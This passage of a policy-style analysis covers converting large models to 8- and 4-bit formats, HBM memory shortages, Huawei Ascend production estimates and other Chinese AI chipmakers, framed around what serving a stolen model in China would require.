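2. They run sample text through the model and record how large the activations become in each layer. This is calibration. In a mixture-of-experts model, some experts see very little of an ordinary sample, so Huawei enlarged the sample until every expert had received at least four examples.
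3. They set the scales. Each output channel of a weight matrix, meaning all the weights that feed one output number, gets a fixed scale. Activations get a fresh scale for each token while the model runs, because their range changes with the text.
4. They tame the outliers. In DeepSeek's attention layers, activations had a range 10 to 100 times as wide as the weights. A method called SmoothQuant divides the troublesome activations by some factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. The product stays the same, since (w × 10) × (x ÷ 10) = w × x, but both sides become easier to round.
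5. They correct errors as they go. With a method called GPTQ, the software rounds some of the weights and then adjusts those it has not yet rounded, so that the layer's output stays as close as possible to the original.
6. They compare the converted model's answers with those of the original.

Huawei also converted the part of the KV cache with the most stable values. It converted the data that passes between chips too, which cuts network traffic.

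None of these steps would stop a thief, who could take the calibration sample from public text and have the stolen model write more. The most likely weak spot is an expert that specialises in something rare, such as an obscure programming language or a branch of chemistry, because a general sample may hardly activate it and a general test may not show if it gets worse. Someone who stole the model for a specialised use would need to calibrate and test it on that material. The FP16 version is a good reference for such a test because it keeps the FP8 weights exact, though it needs more chips.

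### How much ability conversion costs

The CloudMatrix paper has the best evidence on the accuracy of a large model at 8 bits. SiliconFlow, a Chinese cloud company that worked on the project with Huawei, converted R1 to INT8 and compared it with DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. The INT8 version scored lower on eleven and higher on five. The differences ranged from 0.7 points below DeepSeek's service, on a test of Chinese factual questions, to 2.1 points above. On average the INT8 version scored 0.1 points higher, so the differences look like noise. The benchmarks mostly pose short questions, though, so they would miss small errors that might accumulate when an agent works through hundreds of steps.

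Some models need calibration to work well in HiFloat8. Luo, Zhang and colleagues simulated the format on existing hardware, because no chip supported it at the time, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Direct conversion raised the perplexity of LLaMA-65B only from 3.13 to 3.16, but it raised that of OPT-66B from 7.74 to 106.9, which made the model useless. Calibration with SmoothQuant brought OPT-66B back to 7.92.

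Zhao and colleagues tested weights and activations together on Qwen3-8B and on openPangu-7B, a small Huawei model. The table gives the average loss across four benchmarks with simple rounding, relative to the 16-bit model.

| Format | Loss on Qwen3-8B | Loss on openPangu-7B |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | none | 0.5% |
| MXFP8 | none | 1.4% |
| HiFloat8 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| INT4 | 72.3% | 67.4% |
| MXFP4 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
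| NVFP4 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| HiFloat4 | 3.5% | 3.0% |

INT4 severely degrades both Qwen3-8B and openPangu-7B. Qwen3-8B's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 78% to under 3%. With better treatment of outliers, HiFloat4's losses fell to between 2% and 3%. They rose again when the KV cache was also stored in 4 bits, to 3–4% on Qwen3-8B and 11–14% on openPangu-7B. The added loss from a 4-bit cache matters most for agents, which need the largest caches.

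Larger models seem to tolerate 4 bits better. In the HiFloat4 paper, Luo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and an earlier, 560-billion-parameter LongCat, using Ascend 910B chips to simulate the formats. They converted the attention and expert layers but not the router. NVFP4 lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's average score over ten benchmarks by 0.6 points, or by 0.2 with Nvidia's recommended extra scaling. With HiFloat4, the model scored a point higher than the original, which can only be chance or a quirk of the tests. LongCat lost 3.8 points with NVFP4, mostly because its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 59 to 39.

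The LongCat result is weak evidence against NVFP4. The unconverted model scored 59 on MMLU, below the 67 that the same paper reports for Llama 3 8B, a model about a seventieth of its size, so something in the test set-up may have been wrong. Luo and colleagues also have a rival format to promote. Huawei or its partners produced all these accuracy figures. The INT8 result is the most convincing, because the team ran the converted model on real Ascend hardware and compared it with a public service. The claim that HiFloat4 preserves a frontier model's abilities still needs an independent test, preferably on a model that no Chinese lab designed.

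### When 4-bit speed matters

The B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4 and the 950 reaches 2, a gap that matters most in prefill. At full FP4 speed, the 100,000-token prompt in the earlier example would take about 4.8 seconds on a 950 and about 0.7 on a B300. Moving from 8 bits to 4 cuts the B300's time to a third but only halves the 950's.

A chip reaches its FP4 speed only when both weights and activations are in 4 bits. Luo and colleagues say that MXFP4 loses too much accuracy on activations, so developers use it only for weights, as OpenAI did in its open GPT-OSS models, and the chip's 4-bit arithmetic goes unused. Blackwell owners can use NVFP4 instead. Huawei's alternative is HiFloat4, and how much of the 950's 2 PFLOPS an operator can use may depend on whether HiFloat4 works as well as Huawei says.

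Using 4-bit weights speeds up decode even if the arithmetic stays in 8 bits. With the weights at 4.5 bits, the maximum decode speed for a single request rises by a factor of about 1.8 on both the 950DT and Nvidia's B300. The B300 therefore stays twice as fast, and its much larger lead in FP4 arithmetic does not widen the gap.

Heavy batching is an exception because it uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The smaller V4.1 Flash has a reported speed of 6,800 tokens a second on one 950DT. To match that, the 48-billion-parameter model would need about 0.65 PFLOPS, or two-thirds of the chip's FP8 peak. Few chips sustain that share of their peak, so the 950DT's arithmetic could limit a larger stolen model even in decode.

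## Memory supply and how many chips China can make

Even a well-converted stolen model needs chips with fast memory, and the supply of that memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's 2026 output. Chinese factories can make far more Ascend processors than they can pair with HBM. Epoch AI therefore estimates production by adding up Huawei's sources of memory, and gets 1.5 million Ascends for 2026. Only about half of those chips have enough bandwidth to be good at decode.

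### Making a stack of HBM

HBM is a stack of ordinary computer memory (DRAM) dies on a base die that passes data to and from the processor. Making it takes roughly six steps.

1. The memory maker prints DRAM dies on a silicon wafer.
2. It etches thousands of holes through the silicon and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry signals and power between the layers.
3. It glues the wafer to a stiff carrier, grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, and cuts it into dies.
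4. It sorts out the dies that work and bonds eight or twelve of them on top of one another.
5. It tests the finished stack.
6. A packaging firm mounts several stacks beside the processor on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring.

A stack of HBM3E, the generation most of today's AI chips use, has 1,024 data lines and moves up to 1.2 TB/s. It holds 24 GB with eight layers or 36 GB with twelve, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. The 950DT has four stacks. Huawei lists 96 GB and 144 GB versions with the same speed, and Epoch AI infers that the smaller one uses eight-layer stacks.

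One bad layer can ruin a whole stack, so taller stacks fail more often. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that at ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, 35% of dies for eight-layer HBM3 pass their tests and 70% of the stacks built from them work, for an overall yield of about 25%. At that rate, CXMT must make about 130 dies to get the 32 that a 96 GB 950DT needs. If every layer carries the same risk, a 70% success rate for eight-layer stacks implies about 59% for twelve-layer stacks.

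American controls make several of these steps harder. CXMT has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so it prints its finest patterns in several passes, and each pass adds cost and chances for defects. The controls also cover the newest machines for bonding HBM3 and the tools that fill the vias, but they have wide gaps. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that older bonding machines do the same job more slowly at little extra cost, and that CXMT could still buy leading equipment for the vias from Japanese suppliers. Wang and colleagues think that stacking is CXMT's main obstacle and that the company lacks experience with it. Even the leading Korean manufacturers lose twelve-layer stacks to cracked dies and heat.

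CXMT also has a financial reason to make little HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and the worldwide memory shortage has made those bits very profitable. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues estimate that it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect government pressure to help raise that to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by 2028.

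### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Each kind of Ascend needs a different kind of memory, so Epoch AI estimates them separately.

1. **950PR.** Epoch AI takes the figure of 750,000 from a report of Huawei's shipping plans, and reasons that CXMT makes enough slower, non-HBM memory to supply them.
2. **910C from the stockpile.** Of the 13 million foreign stacks that China bought before the controls, each holding 16 GB, Epoch AI gives Huawei 80%, or 166 million GB. It assumes that a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, so the 300,000 910Bs (the 910C's predecessor) and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei built in late 2024 and 2025 used up about 122 million GB. The rest is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The old stacks are too small and slow for the 950DT.
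3. **910C saved by smuggling.** Epoch AI looked at unusual jumps in the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung memory, and converted the excess into memory at $15 per GB. It estimates that HBM smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips and left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026.
4. **950DT with Chinese HBM.** Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis' wafer figures and gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM, plus everything from XMC, a smaller Wuhan chipmaker that it assumes produces a tenth as much. CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year, and a wafer takes about five months to become a finished Ascend. Allowing for both delays cuts the result to a quarter, about 240,000 chips.
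5. **950DT with smuggled HBM.** The method used for 2025 gives another 80,000.

In the table, the bandwidth column divides each chip's rated memory bandwidth by the H100's 3.35 TB/s.

| Chip and memory | Units | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| 910C, stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 | 410,000 |
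| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 290,000 |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 | about 1.15 million |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, which works out to 23 million H100 equivalents. That puts Huawei's share at just under 4%, and it would reach only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's range.

Bandwidth is the better measure for serving, but Epoch AI published a bandwidth projection only for chips with Chinese HBM. It projects that those chips will have 1.4% of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% of its arithmetic capacity. The 2026 projection implies that Nvidia ships about 20 million H100s' worth of bandwidth. If so, all 1.5 million Ascends together have between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's bandwidth, a share about 1.5 times as large as their share of arithmetic capacity.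 The 950PRs contribute nearly a third of the Ascends' bandwidth, but each chip has so little that it decodes slowly.

The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but several parts of it are uncertain. Half of it is based on a shipping plan. XMC may contribute nothing, since Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found that XMC's HBM line had been under construction since early 2024 with no confirmed output. Removing XMC would lower the estimate by fewer than 30,000 chips.

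The 950DT's schedule matters more, because if most of the 320,000 slip into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output falls to about 1.2 million chips and its total bandwidth falls by a third. At the start of December, Eric Xu said that supernodes built on the 950DT were still in testing and that volume supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026). Huawei has delivered some of the chips, since DeepSeek already serves customers on them.

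Xu also said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of 910Cs. At 384 chips each, that is more than 384,000 chips. This is compatible with Epoch AI's count of roughly one million 910Cs for 2025 and 2026 together, but it is a weak check because Huawei also sells the 910C in smaller servers.

### The end of the foreign stockpile

Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks, according to Patel and colleagues. About 7 million of them went to China in December 2024, between the announcement of the controls and the date they took full effect. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of the year and Huawei to build fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. They thought CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

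By Epoch AI's count, the stockpile lasted into 2026, somewhat longer than forecast, but the forecast was still fairly accurate. Huawei makes more than a million chips only by building 750,000 of them without standard HBM.

CXMT has had trouble replacing the foreign memory. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues wrote that it was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip it for HBM3E. The Information reported on 31 August that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities (*China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*). Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint called its HBM "unproven at scale" (The Tribune, *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*).

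In late October, Reuters' sources described CXMT as less far along. They said it had sent samples to several chip designers and would start limited production within two months (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, carried by The Standard). Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E stacks worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the Korean market leader. In the August report, "production" probably meant the trial runs that chipmakers do before customers approve a part.

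CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests, one source said. Standard HBM3 moves about 0.8 TB/s per stack, so four stacks would give a 950DT about 3.3 TB/s instead of its rated 4 TB/s. Huawei may avoid this shortfall with its own design. Wang and colleagues say Huawei and CXMT will use custom HBM that can close the gap by departing from the industry standard.

### What the shortage does to prices

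By September 2026, Huawei had raised its indicated price for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. This is another Reuters report based on anonymous sources.

| Chip | Earlier price (yuan) | September 2026 price (yuan) | Yuan per TB/s of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | about 90,000 in January | over 110,000 | 34,000 |
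| 950PR | about 60,000 in January | over 80,000 | 50,000 |
| 950DT | roughly 170,000 to 210,000 in July | over 250,000 | 63,000 |

The July price range for the 950DT is calculated backward from the reported increase. The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor die, so most of the 170,000-yuan price difference between them must reflect the cost of the memory and the premium buyers will pay for it.

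A price of 250,000 yuan is about $37,000, nearly double the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed. At the higher price, Nvidia's B300 gives almost twice as much bandwidth per dollar as Huawei's chip, rather than the same amount, so decoding on Huawei's chips now costs noticeably more than Epoch AI's comparison suggested.

Smuggled memory probably explains part of the rise. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker who told The Information that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Four stacks at that price would cost $16,000. The broker's figure also affects Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. At $15 per GB, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which fits the older price but is about a tenth of the newer one. If the distributors now charge close to $4,000 a stack, their revenue represents far fewer stacks than Epoch AI calculated for 2026.

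950DTs are in such short supply that some companies that ordered them in the two months before December, after a new round of American controls, will not receive them until the second half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, mainly for inference (TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026)). That site would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for all of 2026.

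### The 950PR as a way round the shortage

Huawei can sell the 950PR, which needs no standard HBM, for prefill, the one stage of serving that can do without it. Half of the 950DTs in DeepSeek's December set-up did prefill. An operator who gave that work to 950PRs could use all of its 950DTs for decode and serve up to about twice as many users with the same amount of HBM. The 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's count are more than enough to pair with 320,000 950DTs.

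Sources disagree about what memory the 950PR has. Epoch AI thinks it is close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones. It argues that the image shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM, and that CXMT could not have supplied HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips by the first quarter of 2026, when Huawei was already mass-producing the 950PR. But Huawei calls the memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as one of its "two proprietary HBMs", and Tom's Hardware lists the 950PR card with 112 GB of HBM.

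Both could be partly right. Epoch AI leaves open the possibility that CXMT's memory is a custom design somewhere between the two kinds. Reaching 1.6 TB/s with CXMT's fastest LPDDR5X would take about 1,200 data lines, more than an HBM3E stack has, so Huawei would need an unusually wide connection even with phone memory. Huawei calls the memory HBM, but that doesn't settle the question because the company has not said who makes it or how.

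If the 950PR uses memory similar to LPDDR, CXMT can supply it from its ordinary production lines and Huawei can build as many chips as it can sell. If Huawei's supplier has to stack the memory, the 950PR and 950DT will need the same scarce bonding capacity, and the 750,000 figure is less certain.

### SMIC's wafers and yields

SMIC makes the 950's processors on a 7-nanometre-class process, in which defects are common. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of good dies shrinks exponentially as the dies get larger:

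yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's 137 mm² phone processor, the Kirin 9020. If 70% of Kirin dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. That density gives the following results for the Ascends, which each use two processor dies.

| Chip | Area of each die | Dies on a wafer | Share that work | Finished chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
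| 910C | about 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 7 |
| 950PR, 950DT | about 400 mm² | 140 | 35% | 25 |

The 70% yield is Epoch AI's assumption, and SMIC publishes no yields, so only the comparison between the 950 and the 910C is informative. By shrinking the dies, Huawei gets about three and a half times as many chips from each wafer. On paper it gave up little, since a 950 still has more than half the 910C's 16-bit throughput and adds support for 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

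Chipmakers also recover faulty parts by switching off the broken section and selling the rest as a cheaper model. Huawei's Atlas 350 card seems to be an example. Its memory capacity and bandwidth are both exactly seven-eighths of the 950PR's rated figures, as if Huawei had disabled one memory module in eight, and its arithmetic speed is 22% below the rating. The 96 GB version of the 950DT probably wasn't made this way, because it keeps its full 4 TB/s of bandwidth. Epoch AI points out that a chip with one bad stack out of four would have 108 GB and 3 TB/s. Recovering faulty parts means that more of SMIC's dies end up in products than the formula suggests.

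Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that wafers would not limit Ascend production. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, which they expected to last until about mid-2026. They expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then, and conservatively estimated that capacity at 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They thought SMIC could have supplied dies for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs in 2025 if Huawei had had enough HBM.

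The yields in the table also suggest that memory limits production more than wafer capacity does. At 25 chips per wafer, with a fifth of the chips lost in packaging, the 1.07 million 950-series chips in Epoch AI's count need about 4,400 wafers a month, or about 7% of SMIC's 2026 capacity. Even if the yield were half that, Huawei would need only about 15% of the capacity. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips compete for the same wafers, but memory would still run out first.

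### Could the estimates be too low?

Smuggling is the easiest way for Huawei to get more chips than Epoch AI expects. The US rule of December 2024 bans exports of HBM by itself, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor. According to Stan's account of a report in The Information, one smuggler designs processors too weak for data centres. Packagers elsewhere in Asia attach Korean-made HBM to them, couriers carry the packages in from Hong Kong, and workshops on the mainland heat them until the memory comes off. Many stacks crack or warp in the process. Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will mostly use Korean memory, and asked them to find that memory themselves. The report gives no quantities. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules.

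Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls this scenario implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per GB.

The same test looks better for Huawei when measured by memory bandwidth. If the smuggled memory were as fast as the Chinese memory, Huawei's bandwidth would rise from 3.2% of Nvidia's to about 35%. But wafer supply might then become the limit. Eleven million H100-equivalents would be roughly 11 million Ascend 960s. If a 960 needs twice the silicon of a 950, making that many would take about 73,000 wafers a month, not counting packaging losses. That is nearly all the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2027.

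Serving a stolen model doesn't require catching up with Nvidia, so a much smaller flow of smuggled memory would matter. One million smuggled stacks, less than a tenth of what China bought in 2024, would be enough for about 200,000 more 950DTs after packaging losses, raising Epoch AI's count for 2026 by more than 60%. They would cost $4 billion at the broker's price, which the Chinese state could afford, though it's unclear whether smugglers could find that many.

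Secret production is less plausible. Huawei is building its own chip factories, and Patel and colleagues mention reports that these could together outproduce SMIC, but more processors don't help while memory is short. Hidden HBM lines would help, and they can't be ruled out because Huawei refuses to name its memory supplier. But Huawei has reportedly told its customers to look for Korean memory, which it would be unlikely to do if it had a large secret supply. The known candidates for making HBM secretly are also weak. SwaySure, a Shenzhen company with reported Huawei backing, is building a DRAM line with an older 28-nanometre process, and the analyst Jim Handy doubts that it could make HBM.

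The biggest risk to these estimates is probably that CXMT increases production faster than assumed. Raising its overall yield from 25% to 50% would double its output from the same number of wafers. CXMT is also building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, which Tom's Hardware expects to open around the end of 2026. Patel and colleagues thought China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of CXMT's wafers once the production lines were converted. Ten million stacks would be enough for about 2 million 950DTs.

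Huawei is also working on memory that avoids the steps CXMT finds hardest. It will present its design at a chip conference in early 2027, according to iXBT's *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026). Huawei's supplier would fuse five whole wafers face to face and bond them to a control chip, instead of cutting out dies and joining them by through-silicon vias. Each stack would have 4,096 data lines. Export controls don't cover the wafer-bonding machines, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses similar bonding for its flash memory. The drawback is yield, because a factory that bonds whole wafers cannot throw out bad dies beforehand. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, 59% of the five-layer stacks will work, but if 70% of the dies work, only 17% of the stacks will.

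Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's whole DRAM industry processes 2 million wafers a month, well above some analysts' estimate of 1.4 million, and uses 30% of its wafers for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Figures that would settle the question

CXMT's accounts are the best public source on Chinese HBM. The company earned about 99% of its 2025 revenue from ordinary DRAM and listed no HBM project in its prospectus. It is now listed in Shanghai and reports quarterly. If it sells enough HBM to supply hundreds of thousands of Ascends, those sales should appear in its results during 2027, unless it hides them in another category. Output at the Shanghai plant would be a second indicator. Tom's Hardware says the plant will have room for about 30,000 units a month.

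Teardowns would show where the memory comes from. Analysts who opened the 910C found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Opening a few dozen 950DTs made in different months would show roughly what share use CXMT's memory, and opening one 950PR would show what HiBL 1.0 is.

Prices and delivery times are easier to follow but harder to interpret. A fall in the grey-market price of HBM3E from $4,000 could mean that CXMT's supply had improved or that smugglers had found a better route. If the wait for a 950DT also dropped from a year to a month or two, Huawei would be making many more of them, whichever the cause. The monthly revenue that CoAsia and Faraday publish is one way to track smuggling, but SemiAnalysis believed in September 2025 that this channel had already closed, and the smugglers have probably moved to others.

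## Chinese chips other than Ascend

Other Chinese companies together sell about as many AI chips as Huawei. Most of these chips are weaker than an Ascend, and in 2026 their combined computing power is probably roughly 40% of Huawei's. An operator can't join chips from different companies into one large machine, which is a serious handicap for training but a minor one for serving a stolen or distilled model.

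### Who ships how many

| Maker | Type of chip | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | specialised | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | specialised | 265,000 | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | specialised | 117,000 | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | specialised | 116,000 | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | GPU | 83,000 | about 60,000 |
| MetaX | GPU | 66,000 | not listed |
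| Iluvatar CoreX | GPU | 49,000 | not listed |
| Others | mixed | 133,000 | not listed |

Cambricon's 2025 figure comes from its own accounts. The other 2025 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026), which took them from the Chinese news site Guancha.cn. The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Apart from Huawei's, the 2026 numbers in the table are IDC's market shares multiplied by that total.

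IDC's figures are not fully consistent. It also credits Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon with 95% of all non-GPU chips, which would give the last three about 390,000 chips instead of 320,000. Any of these numbers could plausibly be off by a fifth.

Cambricon is the best documented because it is listed in Shanghai. It made 127,673 chips and boards in 2025 and sold 117,436, according to Cambricon's annual report for 2025 (2026). Cunningham had estimated sales of 142,000, about a fifth too high, while Guancha's estimate of 116,000 was nearly exact. Cambricon's cloud products brought in 6.48 billion yuan, or about 55,000 yuan per chip, slightly less than Huawei charged for a 950PR in January 2026. Cambricon also had 857,057 chips in stock, but that number grew by less than 1% in a year when sales tripled, so most of them are presumably old, low-power parts for cameras and factory equipment.

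Cambricon publishes little about its newest chips. The latest on its website is the several-year-old Siyuan 370, according to 聯合新聞網's *業績大漲4到5倍！寒武紀10年來首次轉虧為盈*. Press reports cited in that article describe the current flagship, the 590, as comparable to Nvidia's A100 from 2020, and put its successor, the 690, at 80% to 90% of an H100. The reports don't specify which kind of performance they mean, but if that range applied to memory bandwidth, the 690 would reach 2.7 to 3.0 TB/s, a little below the 910C. Cambricon had not formally launched the 690 by September but had already raised its price by 20% to 30%, according to TrendForce.

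Five customers accounted for 89% of Cambricon's revenue in 2025. Its largest internet customer is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which has pre-ordered 200,000 chips, according to a Caixin report in 聯合新聞網's *寒武紀上半年賺人民幣逾21億元 營收增幅逐季放緩* (2026). Cambricon aims for at least 13.5 billion yuan of revenue in 2026, or about 225,000 chips at the roughly 60,000 yuan per chip it earned in the first half. ByteDance's order alone would therefore take most of a year's output.

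Among Chinese companies, Alibaba's T-Head sells the most AI chips after Huawei. Its newest is the Zhenwu M890, which it claims has three times the performance of its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*. Baidu's Kunlunxin makes the P800. Alibaba and Baidu both run large clouds and develop their own models, Qwen and Ernie, so they can tune chip and model together much as Huawei and DeepSeek do. Baidu used more than 5,000 P800s to continue pre-training the model Qianfan-VL, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025).

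The GPU makers are smaller but growing fast. Hygon, which also makes CPUs, calls its AI chips DCUs. Moore Threads, founded in 2020 by a former head of Nvidia's China business, sells the MTT S5000. According to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), it took in 1.55 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. MetaX took in 1.5 billion yuan in the same quarter. According to TrendForce, Iluvatar CoreX has doubled its shipments to ByteDance this year to 100,000 GPUs, partly by sending it chips that Iluvatar had meant to use itself. Cunningham reports more than 10,000 deployed GPUs for Biren and lists Enflame as a source of further capacity, without giving a number.

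Tom's Hardware, citing the research firm TrendForce, reports that ByteDance and Tencent are among the companies with custom AI chips. Neither company appears in the 2025 shipment list. For now, ByteDance relies on Huawei, Cambricon and Iluvatar, in that order, for its domestic chips.

There is much less evidence about which large models these chips serve. Cambricon's inference software now runs the GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models, according to National Business Daily, and Cambricon supported DeepSeek-V3.2 on its release day. But "adapting" a model to a chip only means that it runs correctly. Cambricon's sales to ByteDance and banks suggest heavy use, but none of these chipmakers has published a result like DeepSeek's for the 950DT, which gives the speed per user for a named model under live traffic. A planner could count on these chips to run an open Chinese model but would have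 to guess the speed.

### General GPUs and specialised chips

A GPU has thousands of small cores that can run almost any program in parallel. A specialised chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), uses most of its area for blocks that multiply large matrices, and software plans in advance what each block does. The chip needs less control circuitry, so a designer can get more arithmetic from the same silicon and electricity. But an operation the designers didn't foresee may run on a few slow general-purpose cores.

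Specialised chips suit serving because a service runs the same model for months. If engineers spend three months making a fleet of 100,000 chips 20% faster, the gain equals 20,000 extra chips. A research group that tries a new architecture every week would have moved on to another before that work was finished. The Next Web argues that specialised chips fit China, where companies concentrate on getting applications to hundreds of millions of users. Su Lian Jye, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the publication that these chips make sense for companies with strong engineers and a clear plan, while companies with mixed workloads still tend to prefer GPUs.

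A state with one stolen model would have a clear plan but might not have enough engineers to carry it out. If the model came from a lab that uses Nvidia chips, a Chinese GPU would probably be easier to start with because it works similarly to Nvidia's.

Specialisation also doesn't increase memory bandwidth, which usually limits decode. Cambricon's 690 needs HBM as much as any GPU does. The Next Web cites Morgan Stanley data in which the 690 and Huawei's Ascend 950 cards generate 50% to 150% more tokens a second than Nvidia's H20. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed far more than its memory, so a test with long prompts and short answers would favour the Chinese chips. The comparison is of little use unless the reader knows which model was run and how many tokens a second each user received.

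The fall in China's GPU shipments may not mean the country is moving away from GPUs, because Nvidia accounts for the whole decline. According to IDC, specialised chips overtook GPUs in the first half of 2026, with shipments up nearly 80% to 1.016 million while GPU shipments fell 26% to 991,000. But IDC's percentages imply that shipments of GPUs from AMD and Chinese makers rose from about 130,000 to 313,000. They grew faster than specialised chips, though from a much smaller base.

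### Why the fleets do not combine

Suppose a lab has 10,000 fast chips and adds 10,000 chips from another maker that are half as fast. If all 20,000 get equal shares of each training step, the fast chips are idle half the time, and the larger cluster does only as much work as the fast chips did alone. If engineers instead gave each slow chip half as much work as a fast one, the cluster could in theory match 15,000 fast chips.

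In practice it would be worth less, because the chips must also exchange data at every step. Each maker has its own links between chips and its own library, such as Huawei's HCCL or Nvidia's NCCL, for moving data directly from one chip's memory to another's. Data passing between two makes would normally have to go through the servers' ordinary network, which is much slower. The makers' programming tools also differ. Cambricon's chips have their own instruction set and programming language, called BANG, while Moore Threads has a software platform called MUSA. Number formats vary too, so two makes may round the same calculation differently, and the resulting errors are very hard to trace in a run that lasts weeks.

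Some companies use chips from several makers. Hugging Face reports that Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, trained its Ling model on clusters of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips. It isn't clear whether any single run used all three, and Cunningham finds little public evidence of anyone training one model across several makers' chips. A lab would usually do better to use its best uniform cluster for the main run and the rest for experiments, evaluations and fine-tuning.

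Serving is much easier to divide among different makes of chip because requests don't depend on one another. Suppose an Ascend cluster can handle 600 conversations at once, a Cambricon cluster 250 and a T-Head cluster 150. A simple program that sends each new conversation to a cluster with room gives the operator capacity for 1,000, and the clusters don't have to communicate with one another. Several Chinese platforms, including SenseTime's SenseCore and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink, already assign work to different makes of chip.

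This still limits how the operator can route work. A conversation's KV cache is laid out for one make of chip, so a user's later requests should normally go to the cluster where the conversation started. Moving the conversation elsewhere would mean processing its whole history again. Spare prefill capacity on one make also can't easily help with decode on another.

Porting is the larger burden, because the operator must repeat it for every make of chip, and it takes as much work for 2,000 chips as for 200,000. TileLang, the portable kernel language, reduces the work but doesn't remove the tuning. For an open model, the chipmakers do much of the porting themselves, which is how Cambricon could support DeepSeek-V3.2 on the day of its release. The holder of a stolen model would have to do the work alone or give the weights to engineers at each chipmaker, adding to the risk of a leak each time.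 It would probably port the model to Ascend first, perhaps to Cambricon or T-Head if it needed more capacity, and leave the small makers' chips to serve ordinary open models. Using other chips for open models would still help, since every Cambricon card that runs Qwen for office workers frees an Ascend for other work.

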